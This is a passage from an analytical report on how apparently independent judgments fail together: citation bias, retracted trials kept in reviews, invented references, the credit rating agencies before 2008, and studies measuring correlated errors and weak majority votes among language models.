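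Counting studies instead of reports corrects only for repetition. Greenberg's four supportive papers would still have counted as three or four studies, even though they all came from one laboratory and had similar technical weaknesses. Two trials with different registration numbers can also share a flawed method.

Reading the cited paper would expose most of the distortions in Greenberg's table. Anyone who looked up the 1980 letter could have seen within a minute that its patients were in hospital. But reading the cited paper would not expose citation bias, since someone could read all four supportive papers carefully and never learn of the six contrary ones. To find those, a reader has to search the literature without relying on the reference lists, as systematic reviewers do.

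*Micropublications*, which builds on Greenberg's work, proposes a format in which authors cite individual claims instead of whole papers, and readers can follow each claim back to the data and methods behind it. Readers would notice sooner if a chain of citations ended in a hypothesis or led nowhere.

### Retracted trials that stay in use

A journal retracts a paper to warn readers not to rely on it. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found that 847 systematic reviews had included data from 312 of them.

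Of those reviews, 324 (38 per cent) came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials, so the reviewers could have discovered the problem by checking. The other reviews came out before the retractions. Half of the 1,330 retractions came more than 21 months after the trial's publication. Most of the affected reviews were never corrected.

The researchers recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4 per cent of them, so a treatment that had seemed better now seemed worse, or the reverse. In 16 per cent, the result gained or lost statistical significance, the usual threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. In about four in five, neither changed. Changes were more likely in meta-analyses with few studies, and 5 per cent of all affected meta-analyses consisted entirely of retracted trials.

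One review compared two drugs for nausea after surgery using 19 trials. Removing the retracted trials left only three, and the apparent advantage of one drug disappeared.

Removing the retracted trials substantially changed the conclusions of meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents had used evidence from those reviews. These documents did not necessarily all give bad advice. One guideline, for example, drew on the review of the two nausea drugs but did not use that comparison. But the researchers searched only for documents in English and missed guidelines that relied directly on retracted trials, so the true number may be higher.

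Retraction fails here for much the same reason as the DIA's fabrication notice did. The warning is attached to the original trial, but doctors are more likely to read a review or guideline that used it. Xu, Fan and colleagues recommend that reviewers check several databases for retractions before they finish, and that authors and editors update reviews if one of their trials is later retracted. They acknowledge that editors still need a way to flag the affected reviews. Registration numbers could help trace a trial's results, but 81 per cent of the retracted trials had no registration.

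### References to papers that do not exist

Until recently, most false citations pointed to a real paper. Language models can invent references with plausible titles and authors, and some researchers copy these into their papers without checking them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references are also hard to match with a known work, for example because the title is garbled. The researchers therefore measured how often this happened before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the later increase to invented references.

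The researchers estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) into journals, and found that about 85 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Estimates of the rate of invented references in biomedical papers differ widely. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that Topaz and colleagues identified 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about 1 in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues put the rate in their biomedical sample at about 1 in 370 in August 2025. The estimates cover different periods, and Topaz's team counted individual references while Zhao's estimated an increase over a baseline, so the true rate remains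 uncertain.

The evidence of an increase is stronger. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that, in Topaz's data, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) confirmed three invented references at a computing education conference in 2025 and 17 at the same conference a year later. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that roughly one in twenty papers at two leading computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented.

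An invented reference can seem real once other papers repeat it. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists even works it has found only in other papers' references. According to Information Matters, a researcher who searches for an invented title may therefore find an entry with several citations and conclude that the paper exists. A similar loop kept a watch's wrong release date on Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations in other papers. Their own check accepts a reference as valid if several papers cite the same title, so it could miss the invented references that have spread furthest.

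It is less clear how these references spread. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in papers from AI and computer security conferences and found several wrong references that each appeared in more than one paper. The most common, a wrong title for a real paper, appeared in 16 other papers. It probably came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers rather than from a language model. In another case, they traced how later papers had copied a wrong reference from an earlier one. Copying is plausible, since 39 of the 94 researchers they surveyed admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them.

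But two papers with the same invented reference may not have copied each other. Their authors may have asked the same language model and received the same title. Neither Zhao's team nor Xu and Qiu traced individual references from a model's output into one paper and then into others, so we can't tell from their results how much of the repetition comes from copying and how much from this shared source.

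Editors and researchers disagree about whether journals should retract every paper with an invented reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former medical journal editors, Bauchner and Rivara, want them to, partly to make authors check their references. Topaz and David Resnik, who studies research integrity, would retract a paper only if the invented reference is important to its conclusions.

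Checking citations before publication would be simpler, and Russinovich and colleagues ran an automated check for about four US cents a paper. The check can show that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the claim. It would have passed citations of the 1980 letter and almost every citation in Greenberg's network. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim it does not make is more common than inventing a reference, and harder to detect.

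## Why did the credit rating agencies make the same mistake before 2008?

The three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, often grade the same security, so an investor who bought a mortgage security in 2006 might have seen top grades from two or three of them. Unlike the authors who repeated the claim about muscle disease, each agency had done its own calculation. But the agencies had much the same information, made similar assumptions and were paid by the same banks. When American house prices fell, many of their grades proved wrong at the same time.

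### How risky home loans became AAA securities

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower *defaults* if it fails to pay what it owes. Agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB and so on down to C or D, with pluses and minuses in between. Each step is a *notch*. Fitch estimated that 0.19 per cent of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 3.74 per cent of BBB bonds and 13.53 per cent of BB bonds (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*).

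Banks made AAA securities from much riskier loans. A bank would sell a large number of mortgages to a separate company set up to hold them. That company issued *mortgage-backed securities*, which paid investors out of the homeowners' monthly payments. It divided the securities into *tranches*, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. Holders of the junior tranche took the first losses, in return for a high interest rate. Holders of the senior tranche lost money only after the tranches below had lost everything, so they bore less than the average risk of the mortgages. Benmelech and Dlugosz report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that issuers typically turned 70 to 85 per cent of such a deal into AAA tranches.

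Banks then repeated the process with tranches that were harder to sell. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of debts divided into tranches, and by 2006 many CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities or of other CDOs. Many of the underlying loans were *subprime* mortgages, which are loans to people with poor or short credit histories. Lenders made $96.8 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006.

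Few investors studied the loans themselves. According to Coval and colleagues, investors left that work to the agencies and assumed that a AAA rating meant the same for a mortgage security as for a company's bond. International banking rules encouraged this reliance by requiring banks to hold only half as much capital against possible losses on AAA securities as on other investment-grade securities (those rated BBB− or higher).

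### Two bonds and the risk that both default

Coval and colleagues use a pool of two bonds to explain the agencies' problem. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. The pool issues a junior claim, which pays $1 unless either bond defaults, and a senior claim, which pays $1 unless both do.

The senior claim's risk therefore depends on how often the bonds default together. *Default correlation* measures this. It is 0 if one bond's default makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if the two always default or survive together. If each bond defaults with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both default is

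p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent.

| Default correlation | Chance that the second bond defaults if the first has | Chance that the senior claim loses | Chance that the junior claim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Dividing the pool into claims does not remove any risk. The last two figures in each row add up to 20 per cent, so a higher correlation only moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one. An agency that assumed independence when the true correlation was 0.3 would underestimate the senior claim's risk by nearly three-quarters.

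A larger pool can produce more safe claims if defaults are unrelated. Three such bonds can back three claims. The senior one loses 0.1 per cent of the time, the middle one 2.8 per cent and the junior one 27.1 per cent, so two of the three are safer than the bonds. Repackaging junior claims can create more safe ones. The junior claim on two bonds has a 19 per cent risk, but a new pool can buy two of these claims, each from a different pair of bonds, and issue a senior claim with a risk of only 3.6 per cent. If all four bonds always default together, however, that claim's risk is 10 per cent.

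In a more realistic simulation, Coval and colleagues created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and the default correlation within a pool was 0.2. They combined the middle tranches of the 40 pools into a CDO and divided that into tranches too. The CDO's middle tranche received a AAA rating. When they raised the correlation within each pool to 0.6, the tranche's expected payment fell by 25 per cent and its rating fell to C. When they instead kept the correlation at 0.2 and doubled each bond's chance of default to 10 per cent, the expected payment fell by half.

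Mistakes about the loans could therefore do far more damage to a CDO than to an ordinary bond. A mistake in one rating could also carry into the next, so a CDO's AAA rating could look like a new judgment but depend on an earlier mistake about the mortgages. Fitch's CDO model, for example, used past default rates for bonds with each rating. If Fitch had rated a mortgage security too highly, the model would probably underestimate the risk of any CDO that held it.

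### When two agencies are wrong together

Correlation between loan defaults makes the senior tranche riskier. It is separate from correlation between the agencies' errors, which makes a second rating a weaker check on the first.

The same formula applies to rating agencies. Suppose each of two agencies gives AAA to 10 per cent of the securities that don't deserve it. If their errors are independent, both will pass only 1 per cent of the bad securities. With an error correlation of 0.3, both will pass 3.7 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, both will pass 10 per cent, and an investor who insists on two AAA ratings gets no more protection than one who accepts a single rating.

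Loan defaults can be highly correlated when the rating agencies' mistakes are not, and vice versa. If loans tend to default together, agencies can allow for this by awarding fewer AAA ratings. They can also make unrelated mistakes about such loans. Before 2008, however, one of the mistakes the agencies shared was underestimating how likely loans were to default together.

The agencies' ratings agreed closely. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches, most of them backed by home loans, that had been bought by 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.96 to 0.98, and S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81 per cent of the tranches they both graded. This agreement alone does not prove that the agencies shared errors, because accurate agencies would agree too.

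The downgrades are better evidence. On 10 July 2007 S&P warned that it might downgrade 612 subprime mortgage securities, and two days later it downgraded 498 of them. Moody's downgraded 399 on 10 July. These totals don't show how many securities were on both lists, but they do show that both agencies had rated the same kind of security too highly and lowered their ratings in the same week.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that investors had nevertheless paid a premium for CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P. If the two agencies' errors were strongly correlated, the premium bought investors little extra safety.

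### What the agencies had in common

All three agencies relied on loan data from the issuers of the securities they rated. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the agencies after the market collapsed. According to its *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008), they did not verify this data. If a borrower had overstated his income and the issuer had passed the figure on, every agency would have used the same false number. In Senate testimony that April, Coffee (2008) contrasted these ratings with those of ordinary companies, which depend largely on public information such as audited accounts. Auditors can make mistakes, but they have at least checked the figures before the agencies use them.

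More careful analysis would not have fully solved the problem. Three agencies can read the same loan file skillfully and still miss an error in it, just as Bara's readers of one document cannot remove its error by averaging their readings. To learn more, an agency would have needed evidence from outside the file, for example by checking a sample of borrowers' incomes or having their houses revalued.

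The agencies also had little history to work from. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so there were few past defaults to study, and most of the boom coincided with economic growth and rising house prices. On a telephone call in March 2007, analysts at the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what drove its ratings model. Fitch's staff named borrowers' credit scores and a steady annual rise in house prices, as there had been for the previous 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would fail completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long time. In the second case, they said, the damage might reach AA or AAA tranches. A national fall in house prices could affect every loan in a CDO, even if the mortgages behind it came from all over the country.

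Many CDOs were not very diverse. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, home loans backed about 70 per cent of the average CDO's assets, and another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs, also mostly tied to housing. About three-quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. These loans were likely to default together because many borrowers had bought near the peak of the market.

The agencies modelled these risks in similar ways, with CDO software that used versions of a method called a *copula*. The software draws a random number for each borrower, with a chosen degree of correlation between the numbers, and counts the borrower as defaulting if the number falls below a threshold. Analysts repeat this many times to see how often each tranche loses money. The method can represent strong connections between borrowers, but the results depend on the correlation the analysts choose. *Credit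 Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, covers Moody's models for mortgage securities and for CDOs that held them. Moody's had to estimate how strongly loans were connected within a mortgage pool, and then how strongly the securities from different pools were connected within a CDO.

Van Deventer and Imai, whom Benmelech and Dlugosz quote, had already warned in 2003 that common rating models ignored how a recession or another large shock could make many borrowers default at once. The agencies had recently experienced a smaller failure of this kind. In 2002 and 2003, after a recession, they downgraded nearly 5 per cent of all structured securities, by an average of about three notches. Nearly 30 per cent of those downgrades involved CDOs made of risky corporate bonds.

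The agencies also shared a financial incentive to rate generously, because issuers rather than investors paid for the ratings, and an issuer disappointed by one agency could hire another. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from structured products and 32 per cent from corporate bonds, its traditional business. In 2007 an analyst at one agency complained to a colleague that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, then wrote that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The exchange, which SEC investigators found, shows that at least one analyst doubted the ratings, but it does not show how often commercial pressure changed a rating.

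An agency that is the only one to refuse a rating loses the fee immediately and gains little reputation if the security never fails. If all the agencies make the same mistake, each can point out that its rivals made it too. These incentives weaken the concern for reputation that many people had expected to keep agencies honest. In 2005 a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements concluded, partly because of this concern, that conflicts of interest were unlikely to be materially worse for structured products than for ordinary bonds.

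### How far the ratings fell

Downgrades of structured securities were fairly rare before 2007. Moody's made 986 in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. In those nine months, 11,327 of the downgrades, or 31 per cent, were of AAA tranches. Securities backed by home-equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64 per cent of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008.

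The cuts were also unusually deep, averaging 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.8 in the first nine months of 2008. In the recession of 2000 and 2001, when agencies downgraded more than 30 per cent of corporate bonds, the average cut was 1.8 notches. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 AAA tranches from CDOs that Merrill Lynch had arranged in 2007 fell below investment grade. By February 2009 banks, insurers and other financial companies had written off $520.1 billion, including $218.2 billion on CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities.

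These figures describe the worst parts of the market. Moody's downgraded about 7 per cent of all structured securities in 2007. That year it downgraded 31 per cent of the tranches of CDOs backed by mortgage and similar securities, including 14 per cent of the tranches it had originally rated AAA.

A downgrade is also only the agency's own later opinion, so some downgraded tranches may still have paid investors in full. Judged by downgrades, an agency that was slow to admit its mistakes would look more accurate than one that corrected them quickly. But the size of the downgrades and the losses at banks make it hard to explain the downgrades as mere caution after a scare.

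The agencies argued that their ratings failed mainly because of an unusually severe fall in house prices, which would also explain why the ratings failed together. Even if nobody could have predicted the fall, investors would have been wrong to count two ratings as independent, because one event could make both wrong. But evidence about how the agencies arrived at their ratings suggests that the fall in house prices was not the only cause.

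### Models that disagreed and ratings that matched

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that S&P and Moody's often disagreed considerably about how strongly the assets in a CDO would default together, and even about how good the assets were. Yet the two agencies typically awarded AAA to exactly the same amount of the CDO. This suggests that the agencies were not simply feeding the same data into the same model, since their calculations should then have matched.

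The agencies closed the gap by adjusting their models' results. If a competitor made more lenient assumptions, an agency would raise its own rating above what its model supported. The researchers call this "catering", or giving issuers the rating they could get elsewhere.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined one leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs. The agency frequently made the AAA share larger than its main model implied. The usual explanations accounted for little of this adjustment, which tended to be larger when the model allowed a smaller AAA share. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

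The CDOs that benefited most from the adjustments did worse than the others. An adjustment can be justified, since an experienced analyst may know something about a CDO's manager or legal terms that the model leaves out. But if the adjustments had reflected such knowledge, the CDOs that benefited most should have held up at least as well as the others.

Common data and a common blind spot about house prices made the agencies' models too optimistic, but they don't fully explain why the agencies agreed. The models still differed, so investors could have learned something by comparing their results. The adjustments removed much of that information before publication. Under Goldman's test for followers, an agency's agreement adds nothing to a rival's rating if the agency raises its own rating to match whether the CDO is good or bad. The agency can do this before seeing the rival's rating if it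 can guess what the rival would accept.

An investor who saw two AAA ratings could not tell whether both agencies' models had produced that rating or one agency had overruled its model. Publishing each model's result next to the final rating would have shown this. But if agencies had known they would have to publish the results, they might have changed the models' assumptions instead of overruling the models.

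### How issuers chose among ratings

Issuers could also choose which ratings investors saw. In *rating shopping*, an issuer gets preliminary opinions from several agencies and hires the most generous one. Investors never see the less favourable opinions, much as the buyer in the contractor example never saw the unfavourable reviews.

Shopping works only if agencies disagree. Suppose three agencies each wrongly award AAA to 10 per cent of bad securities, and their errors are independent. An issuer that consults all three and needs only one AAA rating will get it for 27.1 per cent of its bad securities, by the same calculation as for the junior claim on three bonds. If the agencies make identical mistakes, the issuer gains nothing by consulting more than one, and the figure stays at 10 per cent. Investors could have used disagreements between agencies to spot bad securities, but shopping let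 issuers exploit them instead.

For example, S&P's model for corporate CDOs assumed no correlation between companies in different industries, which made AAA ratings easier to get. In December 2005 S&P revised its method and warned that it might change the ratings of 35 tranches from 18 deals. Fourteen of the deals had ratings only from S&P. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the bank Nomura, thought the issuers had probably chosen S&P for its lenient assumptions.

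Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in their sample by counting how many agencies initially rated each tranche. About 10 per cent of the tranches had no rating.

| Agencies that graded the tranche | Share of tranches in the sample | Share with a downgrade by January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 13% |
| 2 | 58% | 16% |
| 3 | 26% | 22% |

The kinds of security differed with the number of ratings, so the last column doesn't establish that extra ratings made a tranche worse. When the researchers compared tranches of the same type and age, those with one rating were a little over six percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two. Among AAA tranches, the difference was 13.8 points. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst in the full sample, but not among AAA tranches.

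This supports the idea that issuers shopped for ratings but does not prove it, because they may have had other reasons for getting a single rating. More importantly, more than 80 per cent of the tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping for a single lenient agency cannot explain most of the collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz draw the same conclusion, but add that an issuer could negotiate with two agencies at once and threaten to drop the stricter one, so even two ratings might reflect pressure.

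Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite for CDOs. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of the two. Both results may be correct. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted downgrades up to January 2008, before most of the downgrades had happened, and most of their tranches came from mortgage deals rather than CDOs. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang counted defaults on CDOs.

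Neither study tests what would have happened if the same security had received a second rating. Issuers may have sought two ratings for securities that were harder to assess, to reassure buyers. Still, the two results show that the number of ratings was an unreliable guide to safety. A second rating went with fewer early downgrades for ordinary mortgage tranches but more defaults for CDOs.

In 2004 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements judged that rating shopping was not a significant problem, because CDOs commonly had two ratings. They did not take into account that an agency might adjust its rating to match a competitor's.

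### What the reforms changed

After the collapse, regulators tried to make the agencies less dependent on issuers and to reduce investors' reliance on the agencies. The SEC's examiners had found shortcomings at every agency they examined, and in July 2008 the SEC announced that all of those agencies had agreed to broad reforms.

| Reform | What it requires | Which problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
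| SEC Rule 17g-5 | An issuer shares the data it gives its chosen agency with other registered agencies | Selection and payment by issuers |
| US disclosure of due diligence | Issuers publish the findings of outside firms that review the loans, and agencies publish the reviewers' certificates | Unverified data |
| Section 939 of the Dodd-Frank Act | US agencies remove credit ratings from their regulations | Demand for AAA ratings created by the rules |
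| EU rule on structured products | An issuer that wants a rating hires at least two agencies | Reliance on one agency |

Rule 17g-5 lets a rating agency challenge a competitor's generous rating without being hired by the issuer. The issuer must put the data used for the rating on a password-protected website that other registered agencies can enter. The SEC proposed this change in June 2008, but commenters raised substantial questions about how the sharing would work. The SEC proposed it again in 2009 and adopted it late that year.

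An agency that publishes an unrequested rating has no fee from the issuer to protect. It still works from the issuer's data, so any false income or inflated house value will mislead it too. The rule also allows unrequested ratings but provides no payment for them. Analysing thousands of loans is expensive, and an agency may have little reason to do it for free, especially if it hopes the same issuer will hire it later. The most useful measures of the rule's effect would be how many unrequested ratings agencies publish and how often these are lower than the ones issuers paid for.

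The disclosure rules the SEC adopted in 2014 deal more directly with false data. They let agencies and investors see what an outside reviewer found in *due diligence*, which here means checking a sample of loans, for example by comparing the borrower's stated income with documents. But the rules do not require an issuer to hire an outside reviewer, and if all the agencies rely on one reviewer, its mistakes become a new shared cause of error.

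Dodd-Frank, the main US financial reform law of 2010, also gave issuers more reason to care about loan quality and check their data, because it made them share in the losses. Dodd Frank Update summarises section 941, which generally requires an issuer of asset-backed securities to keep at least 5 per cent of the credit risk, and section 932, which requires rating agencies to have effective internal controls. Having issuers check their data may help more than another rating, because it improves the information every agency uses.

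When a regulation treats AAA securities as safe, a bank or fund may want the rating even if it doubts the rating is accurate, and issuers have an incentive to find an agency that will provide it. Section 939 addresses these incentives by instructing US regulators to replace ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. It does not make one agency's errors independent of another's, and private investors can still require AAA in their contracts.

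Since 2013, the EU has required two agencies to rate a structured finance product independently of each other. The agencies must not belong to the same corporate group or have certain other ownership ties. Regulators can easily check ownership, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch already had separate owners when they made the same mistake before the crisis. The law does not require the two agencies to use different data or methods, and this gap also matters for any rule requiring varied witnesses for AI agents.

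Evidence from before the crisis suggests that the EU rule will have limited benefits. More than 80 per cent of the tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample already had at least two ratings, so the rule would have changed little for them. It would have helped more with the 6 per cent that had only one rating, since the AAA tranches in that group did especially badly. But the issuer still chooses the agencies. In the example of three agencies with independent errors, an issuer that needs two AAA ratings can get them for 2.8 per cent of its bad securities if it can choose any two of the three, but for only 1 per cent if a regulator chooses the two agencies in advance.

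The EU also asks issuers to consider hiring a smaller agency. A new agency might bring a different method, but it also needs to win business from issuers. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P. Adding agencies therefore does not guarantee more independent opinions if issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

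Evidence on the reforms is mostly indirect. SEC (2011) reported that its staff had examined all ten registered agencies and still had concerns about each, although some had improved their operations. Some agencies had apparently failed to follow their own rating methods. The report came too early to judge the Dodd-Frank rules, many of which had not yet taken effect, but it showed that three years of promised reform had not solved the problem.

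The agencies also continued to give ratings that departed from their models after the reforms. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers examined CDOs made of loans to companies and found that 8 per cent of AAA tranches did not meet S&P's modelling criteria. They also found that managers traded loans in ways that made the CDOs look safer by the agencies' standards. A tranche that fails a model's criteria will not necessarily default, and these CDOs contained company loans rather than mortgages. But an investor who saw only the AAA rating still could not tell whether the agency's model supported it.

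## Are language-model agents independent witnesses?

Moody's, S&P and Fitch had different owners, but they used the same data and similar methods, so many of their ratings failed together. AI agents that work for different companies can have even more in common. Two of them may run on the same base model, or on different models trained on much the same text. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes when answering questions or reading documents, but they have done much less to measure this when agents rate other agents.

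### How agents err together without communicating

A shared base model is the most obvious cause, as with the ten agents in the contractor example that all missed the duplicate customers. Different instructions from each agent's owner don't make up for what the model failed to learn in training. Using two models from one developer may not help much. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models from the same family tend to share training data, architecture (the design of the neural network) and ways of failing.

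Models from different developers can also share errors because their training text overlaps, and much of it comes from the public web. If a false claim is common in that text, several models may learn it separately. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that even agents built on different models can therefore form a "monoculture" with the same blind spots.

Developers also train new models on answers written by older ones, often because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. A new model can pick up the older model's mistakes along with its skills. A buyer may have no way of knowing that a model was trained this way, since developers don't always disclose their training data.

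Agents can also read the same sources during a task, even when they run on unrelated models. Two agents might search the web for the contractor and both find the same outdated review. Bara lists overlapping search results among the ways a system of agents can make its own reports depend on one another.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes in two large public collections of multiple-choice answers. Since two models always agree when both are right, the study measured how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

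| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models in the first collection, and 97.5 per cent of pairs in the second, agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. They labelled 450 of these pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had an estimated correlation of 0.65. This figure is less certain than the others because there is no official answer to how well a résumé fits a job. If a human label was odd, every model would seem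 to have made the same mistake.

Pairs of models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points in the Hugging Face collection and 2.2 points in Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points in the Hugging Face collection, the only one with consistent information about architecture.

More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers allowed for these connections. In Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer, when both were wrong, about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. In the Hugging Face collection, the difference was 5 points. Someone who selects models for accuracy will therefore tend to get models that make the same mistakes. This may be partly because accurate models get most easy questions right, so their remaining errors fall on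 the same misleading questions.

Models from different developers may not be independent. The questions that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got wrong made up about 22 per cent of the test, and the two models gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The match is so close that a common origin seems likely, but nobody has shown one.

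### Are the shared errors just tempting or faulty questions?

Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on multiple-choice tests, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting and two students who have never met may choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every model answered each question five times.

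For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly the wrong options in each question attracted models in general. From this and the pair's own error rates, they calculated how often the two would make the same mistake by chance. They then computed

κ = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The observed rate here is the share of cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer, among all cases in which at least one was wrong. κ is 0 if the pair shares errors only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if, whenever one model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer. It averaged about 0.14 both for pairs whose answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts were most alike in meaning and for pairs whose answers were least alike. The models shared more errors than chance predicts, but the excess was much smaller than Kim's raw figures might suggest.

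The correction could be too strict. If all 38 models learned the same falsehood from the web, the other 36 models would repeat it too, and the method would attribute the error to a tempting question. The correction could also be too lenient, because the chance rate uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model would add to the apparent excess.

Similarity of wording did predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou measured how much space a program saved by compressing two models' answers to the open-ended prompts together rather than separately, after adjusting for character frequency. κ was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the least similar. A marketplace could make this comparison without access to the models' internal workings. But the researchers studied only pairs, and did not test whether a group of dissimilar models gives better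 answers.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on only 46 GPQA questions, and calls the comparison exploratory. The last column shows the rate expected if the two models' wrong answers were unrelated but each model kept its own preferences among the letters A to D.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected |
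|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The first two results would be unlikely by chance (probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005), but the third could more easily be a coincidence (0.07). All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, but Ding warns that a minority of GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

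Faulty questions can make models appear to share many errors. *FinExam-10K* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed the same 188 questions from professional finance exams and all chose the same wrong option on 41 of them. But 141 of the 188 questions lacked some of their context. A preference for certain answer letters can also look like shared error. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was this preference, and it depended on one small model. An agent reviewing a contractor has no answer letters to choose from, so this kind of error would not carry over.

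Asking the same model again is even weaker confirmation than asking a different one. In the main part of Ding's audit, 53 people each ran models 50 times per question. In 77 per cent of its GPQA results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and in 48 per cent of those results that answer was wrong.

### What shared errors do to a vote

If models made unrelated mistakes, a vote among many models would be right far more often than any one of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The models had no internet access, so shared search results cannot explain their errors. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the least accurate scored 0.577. A vote among all 15 scored 0.843.

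If the 15 scores had been spread evenly between the lowest and the highest, and the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. At least one model correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions, or about 300 of the 305, but the vote was still wrong on about 43 of those. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, which made them hard to outvote.

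A buyer could not have known to ignore the vote and use the best model, because nobody could tell which model was best until the researchers had marked the answers. A buyer who picked one at random might have got the model that scored 0.577. Past results can help with the choice, but only if somebody has checked them on similar work.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the loss more directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8 per cent). Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

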